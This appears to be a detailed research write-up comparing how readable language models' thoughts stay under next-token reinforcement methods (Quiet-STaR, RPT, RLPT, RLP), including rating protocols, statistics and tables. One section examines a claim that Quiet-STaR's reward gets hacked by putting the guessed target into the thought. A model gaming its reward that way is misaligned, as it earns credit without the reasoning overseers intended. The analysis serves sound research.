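To count garbled thoughts properly, researchers would pick random positions in documents the model had not trained on. At each position, they would save the thought, the context and the probability of the true continuation with and without the thought. They would also need to fix the thought length and report results separately for greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1, since these can produce different kinds of failure.

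If half of 200 randomly sampled thoughts were garbled, the estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 thoughts, the margin would fall to about 3 points. Either sample would be large enough to tell "sometimes" from "mostly". These margins assume the thoughts are independent, so the sampled positions should come from many documents. Thoughts from a single page would mostly measure how the model responds to that page.

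Raters should not know which model wrote a thought. *STaR* (2022), which introduced the question-answering method that Quiet-STaR extends, shows how to hide this. It randomly selected 50 questions that a model had answered correctly both before and after training, and showed twenty crowdworkers the model's explanations from both stages, along with ones written by people, in shuffled order. It also added the same closing phrase to every explanation so that the format would not reveal the source. The workers preferred the trained model's explanations to its earlier ones.

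That experiment measured preference among explanations of correct answers, so it doesn't show how often text was garbled. It does show that human writing can be a poor standard. In the data from which *STaR* took its human explanations, one sentence about rivers and valleys appeared over 400 times, and "This word was most relevant" appeared over 150 times. Both are readable, but the second explains nothing. Raters would need to judge separately whether the language is intact, whether the text loops and whether it relates to the context.

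Raters should answer these questions before seeing how the document continues, because "1 1/" begins to look like reasoning once a reader knows that the robe needs one bolt of white fiber. They can see the continuation afterward, when they decide whether a thought is a near-continuation. For OpenWebMath, raters would also need to know enough mathematics to tell broken notation from unfamiliar notation.

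At least two people should rate each thought, and the researchers should report how far they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each label 80% of thoughts as garbled, they will agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is only 0.5.

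Xu and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 200 of the thoughts in their study. They judged by hand whether each thought explained or implied the true next word, then compared their judgments with GPT-4o-mini's. Kappa was about 0.48, and in roughly a quarter of the examples GPT-4o-mini accepted a thought that the human annotators rejected. They were testing consistency with the next word, not legibility, but the result suggests that researchers should compare a language model with people on the same task before using it to rate thousands of thoughts.

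The count would also need baselines, because a garbled rate of 40% means little if the model wrote equally broken text before training. The most direct baseline is the original Mistral 7B, writing passages of the same length from the same positions after the same dash-like marker. A Mistral model trained on OpenWebMath without thoughts, like the one in the duck-egg comparison, would show how much of any change comes from the training text. Raters should also rate fragments of real web pages that start and stop just as arbitrarily. If they called 25% of those garbled, much of the apparent problem would come from cutting text into short pieces.

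Finally, the researchers should report the share of garbled thoughts separately for thoughts that improved the prediction and thoughts that didn't. They should measure improvement against a prediction made with no thought, since Quiet-STaR's reward only compares thoughts with each other. If 5% of thoughts help, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten helpful ones, too few for a useful rate. Researchers could instead sample 200 from each group, then weight the two rates by the groups' sizes to get the overall rate.

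Even then, the two groups would come from different kinds of text, because thoughts help most at difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of a new step in a proof. Thoughts at those positions might look different whether or not they help. Sampling many thoughts at each position would avoid this problem, because raters could compare a helpful thought with an unhelpful one that the same model generated after the same words.

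## What did reinforcement pre-training find in its thoughts?

Reinforcement pre-training, or RPT, is a method from June 2025 in which a model reasons at length about the next token and then writes down a guess. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, counted keywords that suggest styles of reasoning in the model's thoughts, but they did not count garbled or off-topic text. They also printed parts of four thoughts, all of them readable.

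RPT's thoughts had a much better chance of being readable than Quiet-STaR's. Its model was prompted to reason step by step and could write up to 8,192 tokens, while Quiet-STaR's model had about a dozen tokens per thought and no instructions.

### A reward for an exact guess

The prompt contains a piece of text and asks the model to find the most probable next token. After its thought, the model writes a guess in a marked box. A program then compares the guess with the true continuation, byte by byte (a byte is the unit in which computers store text, and most English characters take one). The match reward is

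r = 1 if the guess is identical to the first l bytes of the true text and a token of the true text ends at byte l,

r = 0 otherwise,

where l is the length of the guess in bytes. The guess can therefore cover several tokens, but it can't stop inside one.

In an example from Dong and colleagues, the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge" and the true continuation is " size and decreases with distance squared". If each word and the space before it form one token, the rewards would be as follows.

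| Guess | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| " size" | 1 | Matches the first token |
| " size and" | 1 | Matches the first two tokens |
| " si" | 0 | Stops inside a token |
| "size" | 0 | Lacks the space before the word |
| " magnitude" | 0 | Makes sense, but the author wrote something else |

Dong and colleagues also tried checking only the first token of the guess, and giving a wrong guess partial credit equal to the probability the model assigned to it. These rewards performed about as well, and none of them scored the wording of the thought.

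At each position, the model writes eight responses, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. If two guesses are right, the average is 0.25, so the two correct responses become more likely and the other six less likely. Quiet-STaR discards negative rewards, but RPT directly discourages a garbled thought that leads to a wrong guess. RPT also discourages endless loops, because a model that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit never writes a guess, but it doesn't penalize a short loop before a correct guess.

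If all eight guesses are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that position. This must have been common at first, because when Dong and colleagues tested their prompt before training, at least one of eight guesses was right at only 8.5% of positions.

RPT sets the KL penalty to zero. Many reinforcement-learning setups include this penalty, which lowers the score as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. It would have pulled the thoughts toward the starting model's ordinary English. RPT used the same learning rate as Quiet-STaR, one millionth, but its main run lasted 1,000 steps, about ten times as long, so the parameters could move further.

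### How much the thoughts improved prediction

Dong and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate reasoning written by R1. They trained it with RPT on OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions.

Most tokens in such text are easy to predict, so Dong and colleagues used a smaller model to find the difficult ones. They measured the entropy of its predictions at each position and removed the positions where it was low. Entropy is low when one token gets nearly all the probability and high when several are about equally likely. They tested the trained model on 200 other OmniMATH samples, with entropy thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the easy, medium and hard splits, so even the easy split leaves out the most predictable tokens.

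| Share of next tokens predicted correctly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, without a thought | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Starting model, with a thought | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT model, with a thought | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

Accuracy with a thought rose from 3.31% to 45.11% on the easy split, but most of that increase only made up for the accuracy the starting model lost when it thought before predicting. The RPT model beat the starting model's direct predictions by 3.5 percentage points on the easy split, 4.1 on the medium one and 3.3 on the hard one.

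Even this smaller gain may not come entirely from the thoughts. The RPT model had extra training on OmniMATH that the starting model lacked, and it could have learned from this how the solutions are usually worded. Dong and colleagues don't report how well the RPT model predicts tokens without a thought, which would help separate the two effects.

The starting model's accuracy of 3.31% shows that general reasoning ability is a poor guide to whether a model's thoughts help prediction. Reasoning raised the same model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, from 48.4% to 68.9%, but it made the model's next-token predictions much worse. The model may have tried to solve the mathematics problem instead of predicting the author's next word, or left out the space before a word. The prompt was partly responsible, since the best of seven versions raised the initial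 accuracy from 3.0% to 6.0%.

### What the printed thoughts look like

One printed thought is about a lesson on calculating the length of a vector. The lesson's text breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words. It also mentions that a new paragraph might follow and comments on the document's headings. Dong and colleagues cut the printed thought off before the model's guess.

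In another example, a text on comparing fractions ends with "20 > 18 x". The model proposes the second fraction, a backslash and another multiplication sign. It then writes that the next token is probably a 2 or a period, tries an example with different fractions, and finally predicts 4. The printed thought contains no clear reason for the change to 4.

In a proof that a series converges, the model writes a plausible final sentence and immediately rejects it. In a geometry problem about two circles, it sets up coordinates and suggests 30/13. It then writes "I'm a bit confused" and later concludes that the next token is a space.

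These thoughts are legible in Emmons and colleagues' sense, since a reader can follow the sentences even when the reasoning makes no progress. The thoughts also stay on topic. They keep returning to the same few candidates, but in new words, so they aren't repetitive in the usual sense.

Dong and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate patterns of reasoning but don't explain how they selected them. They also replaced many passages with ellipses, which could hide a garbled phrase or a loop. The examples show that the trained model can write readable thoughts, but not how often it does.

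Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, printed another RPT thought, which they say they selected at random. They were comparing RPT with their own method, so they had an interest in finding faults in RPT. The text is a solution to a problem about six students leaving a row of seats. Its last sentence begins with "The probability p", describes the case in which nobody has to pass another student on the way out, and breaks off after "is the", just before the word "probability".

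The RPT model produces "probability" almost at once. It then labels the word redundant, because the sentence already begins with "The probability p", and goes through "number", "reciprocal" and "case" before predicting "same". Tian and colleagues call this 1,376-token thought "less coherent" than their own model's, which reaches the right answer in 165 tokens. Their complaint is about indecision, since the sentences are plain English. They also prompted for several possible tokens before a final choice, which invites this kind of back-and-forth.

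Most of the circling may be unnecessary. Tian and colleagues found that RPT's thoughts averaged 872 tokens, compared with 1,305 for the starting model. They also trained the same starting model with a match reward plus a reward for keeping to a shrinking length limit. The resulting model's thoughts averaged 188 tokens, and it predicted 46.87% of tokens correctly across the three levels of difficulty, compared with 35.85% for RPT.

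Tian and colleagues also trained their model on ordinary next-token prediction, so the shorter thoughts don't explain that advantage. When they removed that training and kept the length reward, accuracy fell to 33.84%, two points below RPT. Rewarding brevity therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, although they don't report how long the thoughts were in this test.

### What the keyword counts measure

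Dong and colleagues collected 200 responses from the RPT model as it predicted next tokens in OmniMATH, and 200 from the starting model as it solved OmniMATH problems. They then counted how many responses contained words from each of six groups.

| Group | Words and phrases counted |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | "probably", "something like" |
| Deduction | "summarize", "conclusion", "conclude", "finally", "logically", "consequently" |
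| Divergent thinking | "etc.", "either", "otherwise", "options" and several others |
| Reflection | "wait", "looking back", "initial answer" and two others |
| Transition | "alternatively", "think differently" |
| Breakdown | "break down", "break this down" |

The RPT model used the hypothesis group 161.8% more and the deduction group 26.2% more than the starting model did. The starting model used the breakdown group more. Dong and colleagues conclude that next-token reasoning is "qualitatively different from structured problem-solving".

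That conclusion is reasonable, but the two models were doing different tasks, which could entirely explain the change in wording. Someone guessing how a sentence continues will say "probably" more often than someone solving an equation, with or without training. A better comparison would have given both models the same task. Dong and colleagues had already run the starting model on next-token reasoning to measure its 3.31% accuracy, so they could have counted keywords in those responses.

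The difference in deduction words could also be partly chance. If 20% of the starting model's responses contained such a word, a 26.2% increase would bring the RPT model to about 25%. With 200 responses from each model, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, larger than that difference of roughly 5 points. The increase in hypothesis words is much less likely to be chance because it is so large.

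The keywords also don't measure legibility. An invented nonsense string such as "probably the wait 1 -- of finally" would count toward hypothesis, reflection and deduction. A thought that only repeated "probably" would also count, as would a fluent but irrelevant thought that contained a keyword. A clear thought that goes straight to the right word might contain no keywords.

Finding keywords in a thought also doesn't show whether they affect the guess. Writing "alternatively" might lead a model to generate another candidate, or the model might produce the word as a learned pattern after its answer is effectively fixed. Researchers could test this by deleting or replacing such words and checking whether the final guess changes, but Dong and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

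### A starting model that already wrote readable thoughts

The RPT model's thoughts often refer to "the user", as in "the user wrote", even though the text to be continued comes from a mathematics document. The phrase is probably left over from the starting model's training to answer people's requests, since a reward for guessing the next token doesn't particularly encourage mentions of a user. The thoughts' clear sentences may also come from that training, in which case the match reward only preserved their readability.

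The thoughts stayed readable through 1,000 steps without a KL penalty, which suggests that a match reward doesn't quickly turn fluent reasoning into nonsense, at least in this model and on mathematical text. This doesn't show how thoughts would look in a model that had never learned to reason in sentences. Dong and colleagues list training from an ordinary base model as future work. Hatamizadeh and colleagues later did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but they compared it with RLP on benchmark scores, which don't measure readability.

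In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did start with base models, including Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Base. But they trained these models on instruction-following examples before the reinforcement learning, because a base model can't reliably follow a request to reason and then predict. The models had therefore also learned to write organized responses before the reinforcement learning began.

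Their method, RLPT, has the model predict a whole sentence instead of a token. In one version of the task it predicts the next sentence, and in the other it fills in a missing sentence between two known passages. Few guesses would match the original word for word, so another language model judges whether the guess has the same meaning as the beginning of the true text. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Like RPT, RLPT doesn't score the thought and has no KL penalty.

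Li and colleagues print one thought from the trained model, shortened with ellipses. The text being predicted derives the Fourier transform (a way of describing a function as a mixture of waves) of a function that equals 1 between −a and a and 0 elsewhere. In the thought, the cosine part of an integral gives 2 sin(aξ)/ξ and the sine part gives 0. The model infers that the next sentence should combine them, considers the special case ξ = 0 as another possible topic, and then predicts a sentence stating the formula.

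This thought is easier to follow than RPT's examples. Its parts have labels such as "Identifying the Next Step", and the model reaches its prediction with little wavering. The difference may come from the task, since the next step of a derivation follows from the mathematics, while the next word also depends on the author's phrasing. Li and colleagues describe the steps in a paragraph and say this structure helps explain why RLPT works, but they give no counts, and a single example can't support that explanation.

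### Did Quiet-STaR's reward favor repeating the target?

Dong and colleagues say that their reward avoids a weakness in Quiet-STaR's. In their discussion of related work, they write that Quiet-STaR's reward "tends to be hacked by repeating the target token in the generated rationale". Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. They warn in the same sentence that the shortcut could harm the model, but they give no example, count or experiment to support the criticism.

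A Quiet-STaR thought can't repeat the target, because the model writes the thought before seeing the text that follows. At most, the model can guess the next word and put the guess in its thought. Near-continuations such as the one in Quiet-STaR's set-theory example come close to this and give the criticism some support, but they don't show how often the model stated a guess or whether training made such guesses more common.

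Writing down a guess is also not an easy way to earn reward. Return to the example of two equally likely next tokens, in which a thought picks one at random and changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the model also writes a neutral thought, which leaves both at 0.5. If the prediction made after a thought has full weight and the reward covers one token, Quiet-STaR's formula gives these rewards:

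| Thought | The guess is right | The guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States a guess | 0.25 | −1.10 (discarded) |
| Neutral | −0.34 (discarded) | 0.51 |

Each column occurs half the time, so the guess earns about 0.13 on average and the neutral thought about 0.26, and training would favor the neutral thought. If the guess were right 80% of the time, it would earn 0.20 on average and the neutral thought 0.10. But the reward is meant to encourage better predictions, and a model that can guess correctly 80% of the time between two tokens it had rated as equally likely has made a better prediction.

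The criticism makes more sense as a concern about what the model learns. A thought that contains only a good guess improves the prediction without any reasoning a person could check, so the model may never learn to do more than guess. Researchers can't identify such thoughts just by looking for the target word, because a thought like "The main river through Paris is the Seine" contains the target and also gives a reason for it. They could remove "Seine" and measure how much of the improvement remains. If none does, the rest of the sentence did not help the prediction directly, although writing it might have helped the model arrive at "Seine".

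RPT's match reward doesn't rule out bare guesses either. If the model's entire thought is "size" and it then correctly puts " size" in the box, it earns the same reward of 1 as it would after a page of reasoning. The printed RPT thoughts are full of candidate words, and naming the right one is often the last step before the guess. However, the match reward does remove partial credit. When the reward is the gain in log-probability, a thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.10 to 0.25 always earns something. Under RPT, it earns nothing unless the model then writes the right token.

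## Did thoughts stay readable when likelihood was the reward again?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, rewarded thoughts for raising the log-probability of the true next token. They read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical and relevant to the text. They report this check in one paragraph and one example in an appendix to their RLP paper, which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

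### A reward measured against a lagging copy

RLP scores the true next token twice. The current model predicts it after a thought, and a copy of the model predicts it directly. The reward is

r = ln p − ln q,

where p is the current model's probability for the true token and q is the copy's.

The copy starts out identical to the model and follows it slowly. After each training step, each of the copy's parameters becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the model's current value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind, making rewards too easy to earn. A copy that kept up exactly would bring the rewards toward zero, which they think could encourage degenerate strategies.

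At each position the model writes several thoughts, 16 in the main setup, and the program turns each reward into an advantage:

A = G/(G − 1) × (r − r̄),

where G is the number of thoughts and r̄ is their average reward. The factor in front corrects for the fact that the average includes the thought's own reward. In an example from the paper, four thoughts at one position all make the prediction worse than the copy's.

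| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Advantage | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Training makes thoughts 3 and 4 more likely even though neither helped. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that moving probability from more harmful thoughts to less harmful ones raises the expected reward, and that the least harmful thoughts typically become useful later.

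Subtracting the average also removes the lagging copy from the update, because all thoughts at a position share the same q. If ln q were lower by 0.40, every reward in the table and their average would rise by 0.40, leaving the advantages unchanged. Under the published formulas, the copy therefore does not affect which thoughts training favors. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested four update speeds for the copy and found the best result at the one they use, but the overall scores ranged only from 38.8 to 39.5. These differences may be chance, or the training code may use the copy in a way the formulas omit. Outsiders may not be able to check, since a commenter on the paper's Hugging Face page wrote that the code repository held only a license and a PDF.

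RLP therefore selects thoughts much as Quiet-STaR does, by comparing those written at the same position. Unlike Quiet-STaR, it also makes below-average thoughts less likely, as RPT does. Each token's penalty is smaller in a longer thought, because RLP divides the thought's advantage by its length. With an advantage of −0.4, each token gets −0.01 in a 40-token thought but only −0.001 in a 400-token thought.

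RLP also lacks Quiet-STaR's likelihood loss, which directly trains the model to use its thoughts. The RLP paper's introduction mentions ordinary likelihood training alongside the reinforcement updates, but its description of the method excludes this training. Only the thought tokens produce updates, and the reward is treated as a constant. The model can still get better at using thoughts, because the same parameters write the thoughts and make the predictions.

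### Instructions to think briefly

Much of what a reader sees in an RLP thought may come from the prompt. It instructs the model to think briefly, between two markers, about what should come next, and then to continue the text in the same style, notation and tone, without restating the question or adding commentary. Quiet-STaR's model had no such instruction.

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no separate instruction training. Another commenter on Hugging Face asked how such a model could learn to use the thinking format without examples. It may have learned partly because it could already write orderly reasoning. Its pretraining covered more than 30 trillion tokens, and before RLP it solved 54% of GSM8K's math problems, which would be difficult without writing coherent steps.

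The model can end a thought when the thought is complete, within a limit of 2,048 tokens. This should avoid most of the cut-off sentences that make Quiet-STaR's thoughts look broken.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 during training, which makes unlikely tokens rarer than they would be at temperature 1. Suppose the model gives an ordinary token a probability of 0.97 and a strange one 0.03. At temperature 0.7, the strange token's probability becomes

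0.03^(1/0.7) / (0.03^(1/0.7) + 0.97^(1/0.7)) = 0.007.

If the same choice came up at each of 12 tokens, the chance of at least one strange token would fall from 31% to 8%.

RLP could reward thoughts at every token of a document, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose one random position per document. Each step used 512 documents, so a 200-step run covered about 102,000 positions and produced 1.6 million thoughts. Unlike RPT, which uses a match reward, RLP didn't filter out easy positions.

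The training used no KL penalty to keep the thoughts close to the starting model's language. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried two small penalties, but the overall score fell from 42.17 to 41.35 with one and 41.44 with the other. They didn't report whether the penalties changed the wording of the thoughts.

### What the benchmark scores leave open

RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on a set of mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests from 30.32 to 36.03. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.85. After all three versions had the same further training, the RLP model still led with 42.51, against 39.34 for the original model and 39.90 for the one with extra next-token training. Like Quiet-STaR's benchmark results, these scores don't measure whether a person could read the thoughts.

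Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report that the model's perplexity on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 5.83 to 4.48. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a lower value means better predictions. They contrast this result with training on external rewards, which often pulls a model away from natural language. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, so it could improve even while the model's own thoughts became stranger.

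The scores depended heavily on the model's output length limit. The averages below cover a different set of tests from the main comparison, so the original model scores 34.03 here instead of 30.32. GPQA is a difficult multiple-choice science test.

| Limit in tokens | Overall | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.50 | 2.84 | 16.92 |
| 256 | 14.08 | 13.86 | 15.15 |
| 512 | 24.65 | 46.58 | 17.93 |
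| 1,024 | 38.89 | 75.13 | 20.31 |
| 2,048 | 42.17 | 77.12 | 27.51 |
| 4,096 | 42.21 | 76.50 | 27.27 |
| Original model | 34.03 | 54.16 | 27.52 |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the model scored well below that with every limit up to 1,024 tokens. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. This would happen if the limit also applied during the tests and cut the responses off before the model had finished. That explanation is simpler than short thoughts turning into gibberish, which would also explain Quiet-STaR's unreadable thoughts.

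Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't print any thoughts from the 64-token run. Those thoughts would be the closest comparison with Quiet-STaR's, because they would show what a likelihood reward does when thoughts have to be short.

### Fifty thoughts and the rate of garbling

Hatamizadeh and colleagues analyzed the 50 thoughts manually and describe them as "consistently high-quality reasoning" with correct grammar and strong relevance to the context. They don't say how many, if any, fell short of that.

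Suppose that none of the 50 was garbled. If p is the share of garbled thoughts the model writes in general, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 50 is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

So the sample would be compatible with any rate of garbled thoughts up to about 5.8%. The word "consistently" could also allow for an exception or two. The upper bound would be 9.1% with one garbled thought and 14.8% with three.

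Even the highest of these figures is far from "mostly garbled". If half of the model's thoughts were garbled, a random sample of 50 would almost never have three or fewer failures. But the sample is too small to rule out rare failures. If 1% of thoughts were garbled, a random sample of 50 would include no garbled thoughts about 60% of the time.

The bound applies only to the model and texts that the sample came from, and the paper doesn't identify either. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and to Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. They trained on several kinds of text, including web pages, textbooks and academic papers. A sample drawn mostly from news stories would reveal little about the thoughts a model generates in the middle of an equation.

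Some runs lasted 200 steps and used 170 million tokens of text. Others used a billion tokens, which would take about 1,200 steps at the same rate. Readable thoughts after 1,200 steps would be better evidence than readable thoughts after 200 that the reward does not gradually damage the language.

The paper also doesn't say who rated the thoughts, whether a second person checked them or what would have counted as a failure. If the authors rated them, they knew which method had produced the text and had an interest in its success. This is a bigger problem for judging whether reasoning is "high-quality" than for spotting broken grammar.

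The lack of a baseline is more serious, because Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that the reward "effectively suppresses unproductive generation". To show this, they would have to compare thoughts from before and after training. The original Qwen model might have written equally fluent thoughts in response to the same prompt, in which case the reward only preserved their fluency. Even if 4% of thoughts were garbled both before and after training, a sample of 50 would have a 13% chance of containing no garbled thoughts.

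Even a fluent and relevant thought is "unproductive" if the model predicts no better after it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues could have shown whether the thoughts in the sample were productive by printing the reward next to each one, but they give no rewards for the sample.

### The ornament competition

The thought printed as an example is about a news story in which West Virginia students are making ornaments for a Christmas tree. The text breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The thought begins, "The article is outlining contest logistics." The model then predicts that the next sentence will add a detail, such as "what the winning classes receive", the display of the ornaments or the rules for entries. The thought ends with an instruction to keep the "neutral news tone" and extend the article's structure.

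The thought is readable and on topic, but it sounds like an editor's note to a writer, probably because the model was prompted to match the tone of the text. The paper generally describes the thoughts as scratch work that avoids commentary, but nearly all of this example is commentary on the article.

In Fox News's version of the story, the classes "receive a gift card" for supplies, so the true next word is probably "receive". That word appears in one of the thought's three suggestions, but not as a guess at the next word. Its presence alone might raise its probability, as "forms" may have done for "formed" in Quiet-STaR's magnesium example. Researchers could check by changing "what the winning classes receive" to "the prize" and measuring the probability again.

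The thought forecasts the article quite well. After the gift card, the Fox News version covers the tree's unveiling in December and the address for entries, so all three suggested topics appear. But the reward depended only on the next token, and most of this forecast is irrelevant to whether that token is "receive".

The next word may also have been too easy to predict for a thought to increase the reward much. Suppose the copy gave "receive" a probability of 0.60. A thought that raised the probability to 1 would get a reward of ln(1/0.60) = 0.51, while one that lowered it to 0.10 would get −1.79. Because a bad thought can lower the reward more than a good one can raise it, training may favor bland thoughts that keep several possibilities open. Relatedly, Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average log-probability after different thoughts can't exceed the logarithm of the average probability.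 Thoughts that lead to different predictions therefore give a lower expected reward than a single prediction that averages them.

A diagram that explains RLP on NVIDIA's web page includes a thought that looks more like ordinary reasoning. The thought is that plants, algae and bacteria make food with energy from the sun, so the next token is probably "sunlight". Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't present it as the output of a trained model, so it isn't evidence about how RLP's thoughts look.

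### Which difference from Quiet-STaR mattered?

RLP's result weakens the claim that likelihood rewards by themselves produce unreadable thoughts. Jiang and colleagues had blamed Quiet-STaR's reward for rationales that people found hard to understand. RLP's reward doesn't favor readable wording either, yet its thoughts were apparently fluent. It is harder to say why the results differ, because so much else changed between the two methods.

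| | Quiet-STaR | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Main starting model | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Instructions | None | Think briefly about what comes next |
| Length of a thought | Fixed, often 8 to 16 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Where thoughts occur | After every token | At one random position per document |
| Text the reward covers | Several tokens | One token |
| Temperature in training | 1 | 0.7 |
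| Below-average thoughts | Ignored | Made less likely |
| Ordinary likelihood loss | Yes | No |

Some of these differences should have made RLP's thoughts harder to read. Zelikman and colleagues had the impression that thoughts became more coherent when the reward covered more tokens, but RLP's reward covers only one. RLP also lacks the likelihood loss that ties Quiet-STaR's model to human text. wassname had suggested small model size as a reason for Quiet-STaR's garbling, but if RLP's 50 thoughts came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they were fluent despite its size. None of these factors seems enough to garble thoughts under RLP's other conditions.

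The instructions, the longer limit and the lower temperature all favor RLP, and the newer starting model and the pressure against bad thoughts may too. Any one of these might explain the difference, or it might take several together.

Some later work differs more from Quiet-STaR. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also trains models to think before they predict pretraining text, but the model first learns by imitating thoughts that a teacher model wrote, so any readability might come from the teacher. During reinforcement learning, another language model judges the quality of the text that follows each thought, so the reward is no longer a likelihood.

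Researchers could narrow down the causes most simply by giving the Qwen model RLP's prompt before RLP training and rating its thoughts. If they were already as fluent as the trained model's, the prompt and the starting model would be enough to explain the readability, and the reward would only have to leave it intact. Researchers could then repeat the RLP training without the prompt, and again with a limit of 12 tokens. If thoughts became garbled only under the 12-token limit, lack of space would explain Quiet-STaR's results better than the reward would. Researchers would still need thoughts of the same length from the model before RLP training as a baseline.

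## When do thoughts shrink or disappear instead of becoming garbled?

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two models to think before predicting the dataset's answer to a question. One reward nearly eliminated the thoughts when the answers were mathematical proofs. The average thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9 in one model and from 226 to 5 in the other, and about five of the remaining tokens were formatting. When the answers were short, thoughts stayed hundreds of tokens long.

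The reward works much as it does for web text, except that the target is the reference answer. A mathematics problem usually takes several steps to solve, while many words on a web page can be predicted without any thinking. The target can also be much longer, because the reward covers the whole answer, which can range from a single number to a full proof.

### How rewards treat unlikely answers

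A reward based on log-probability depends on the ratio between two probabilities, while a reward based on plain probability depends on the difference.

| Change in the answer's probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The log-probability reward is about thirteen times as large for the first improvement as for the second, while the plain probability reward is about eleven times as large for the second as for the first.

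The difference becomes extreme for long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Before training, one of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models gave the tokens of reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.287. At that rate, a 100-token proof would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. Training with the log-probability reward raised the average to −1.112, which would raise the proof's probability to about 10⁻⁴⁸. The proof's log-probability would rise by 17.5, but the increase in its probability would be practically zero.

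Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared four main rewards. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they would be:

| Reward | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | ln(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) | −3.91 |
| Average log-probability | −3.91 / 3 | −1.30 |
| Probability | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Average probability | (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 | 0.33 |

They also tested JEPO, a method that scores a group of thoughts by the logarithm of the average probability the model assigns to the answer after each thought. For comparison, they trained some models with a reward for correct answers and others with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict the answer directly from the question.

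As in Quiet-STaR, training with the likelihood rewards includes a second update that teaches the model to predict the true answer after its thought. With the log-probability reward, this update has full strength after every thought. With the plain probability reward, its strength equals the answer's probability, so a model that assigns a very low probability to a long proof learns almost nothing about either the thought or the proof.

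### Thought lengths for short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 3 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason before answering and let it write up to 1,024 tokens.

Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. MATH provided about 7,000 training problems and DeepScaleR about 39,000. The other two, NuminaProof and Alpaca, have mostly long answers and provided about 50,000 training examples each. NuminaProof consists of theorems with proofs, and Alpaca contains general requests, such as to explain a topic, with written responses.

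The table gives average thought lengths in tokens, including formatting. A completely empty thought counts as 5.

| Dataset and model | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answers** | | | |
| MATH, Llama | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| MATH, Qwen | 222 | 381 | 429 |
| DeepScaleR, Llama | 355 | 437 | 340 |
| DeepScaleR, Qwen | 218 | 533 | 481 |
| **Long answers** | | | |
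| NuminaProof, Llama | 474 | 9.1 | 470 |
| NuminaProof, Qwen | 226 | 5.3 | 225 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 134 | 14.2 | 58.6 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 83.7 | 16.7 | 16.6 |

With short answers, the log-probability reward made thoughts shrink early in training, but their length later recovered. These thoughts were useful. The Llama model trained with this reward solved 43.3% of MATH problems with greedy decoding, compared with 14.4% for the model fine-tuned to answer directly. For Qwen, the figures were 56.8% and 18.3%.

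When answers were long, thoughts shrank quickly during training with the log-probability reward and didn't recover. The resulting models predicted answers about as well as models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. On NuminaProof, both methods gave a perplexity of 3.04 with Llama and 2.77 with Qwen. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that training with the reward effectively became ordinary fine-tuning.

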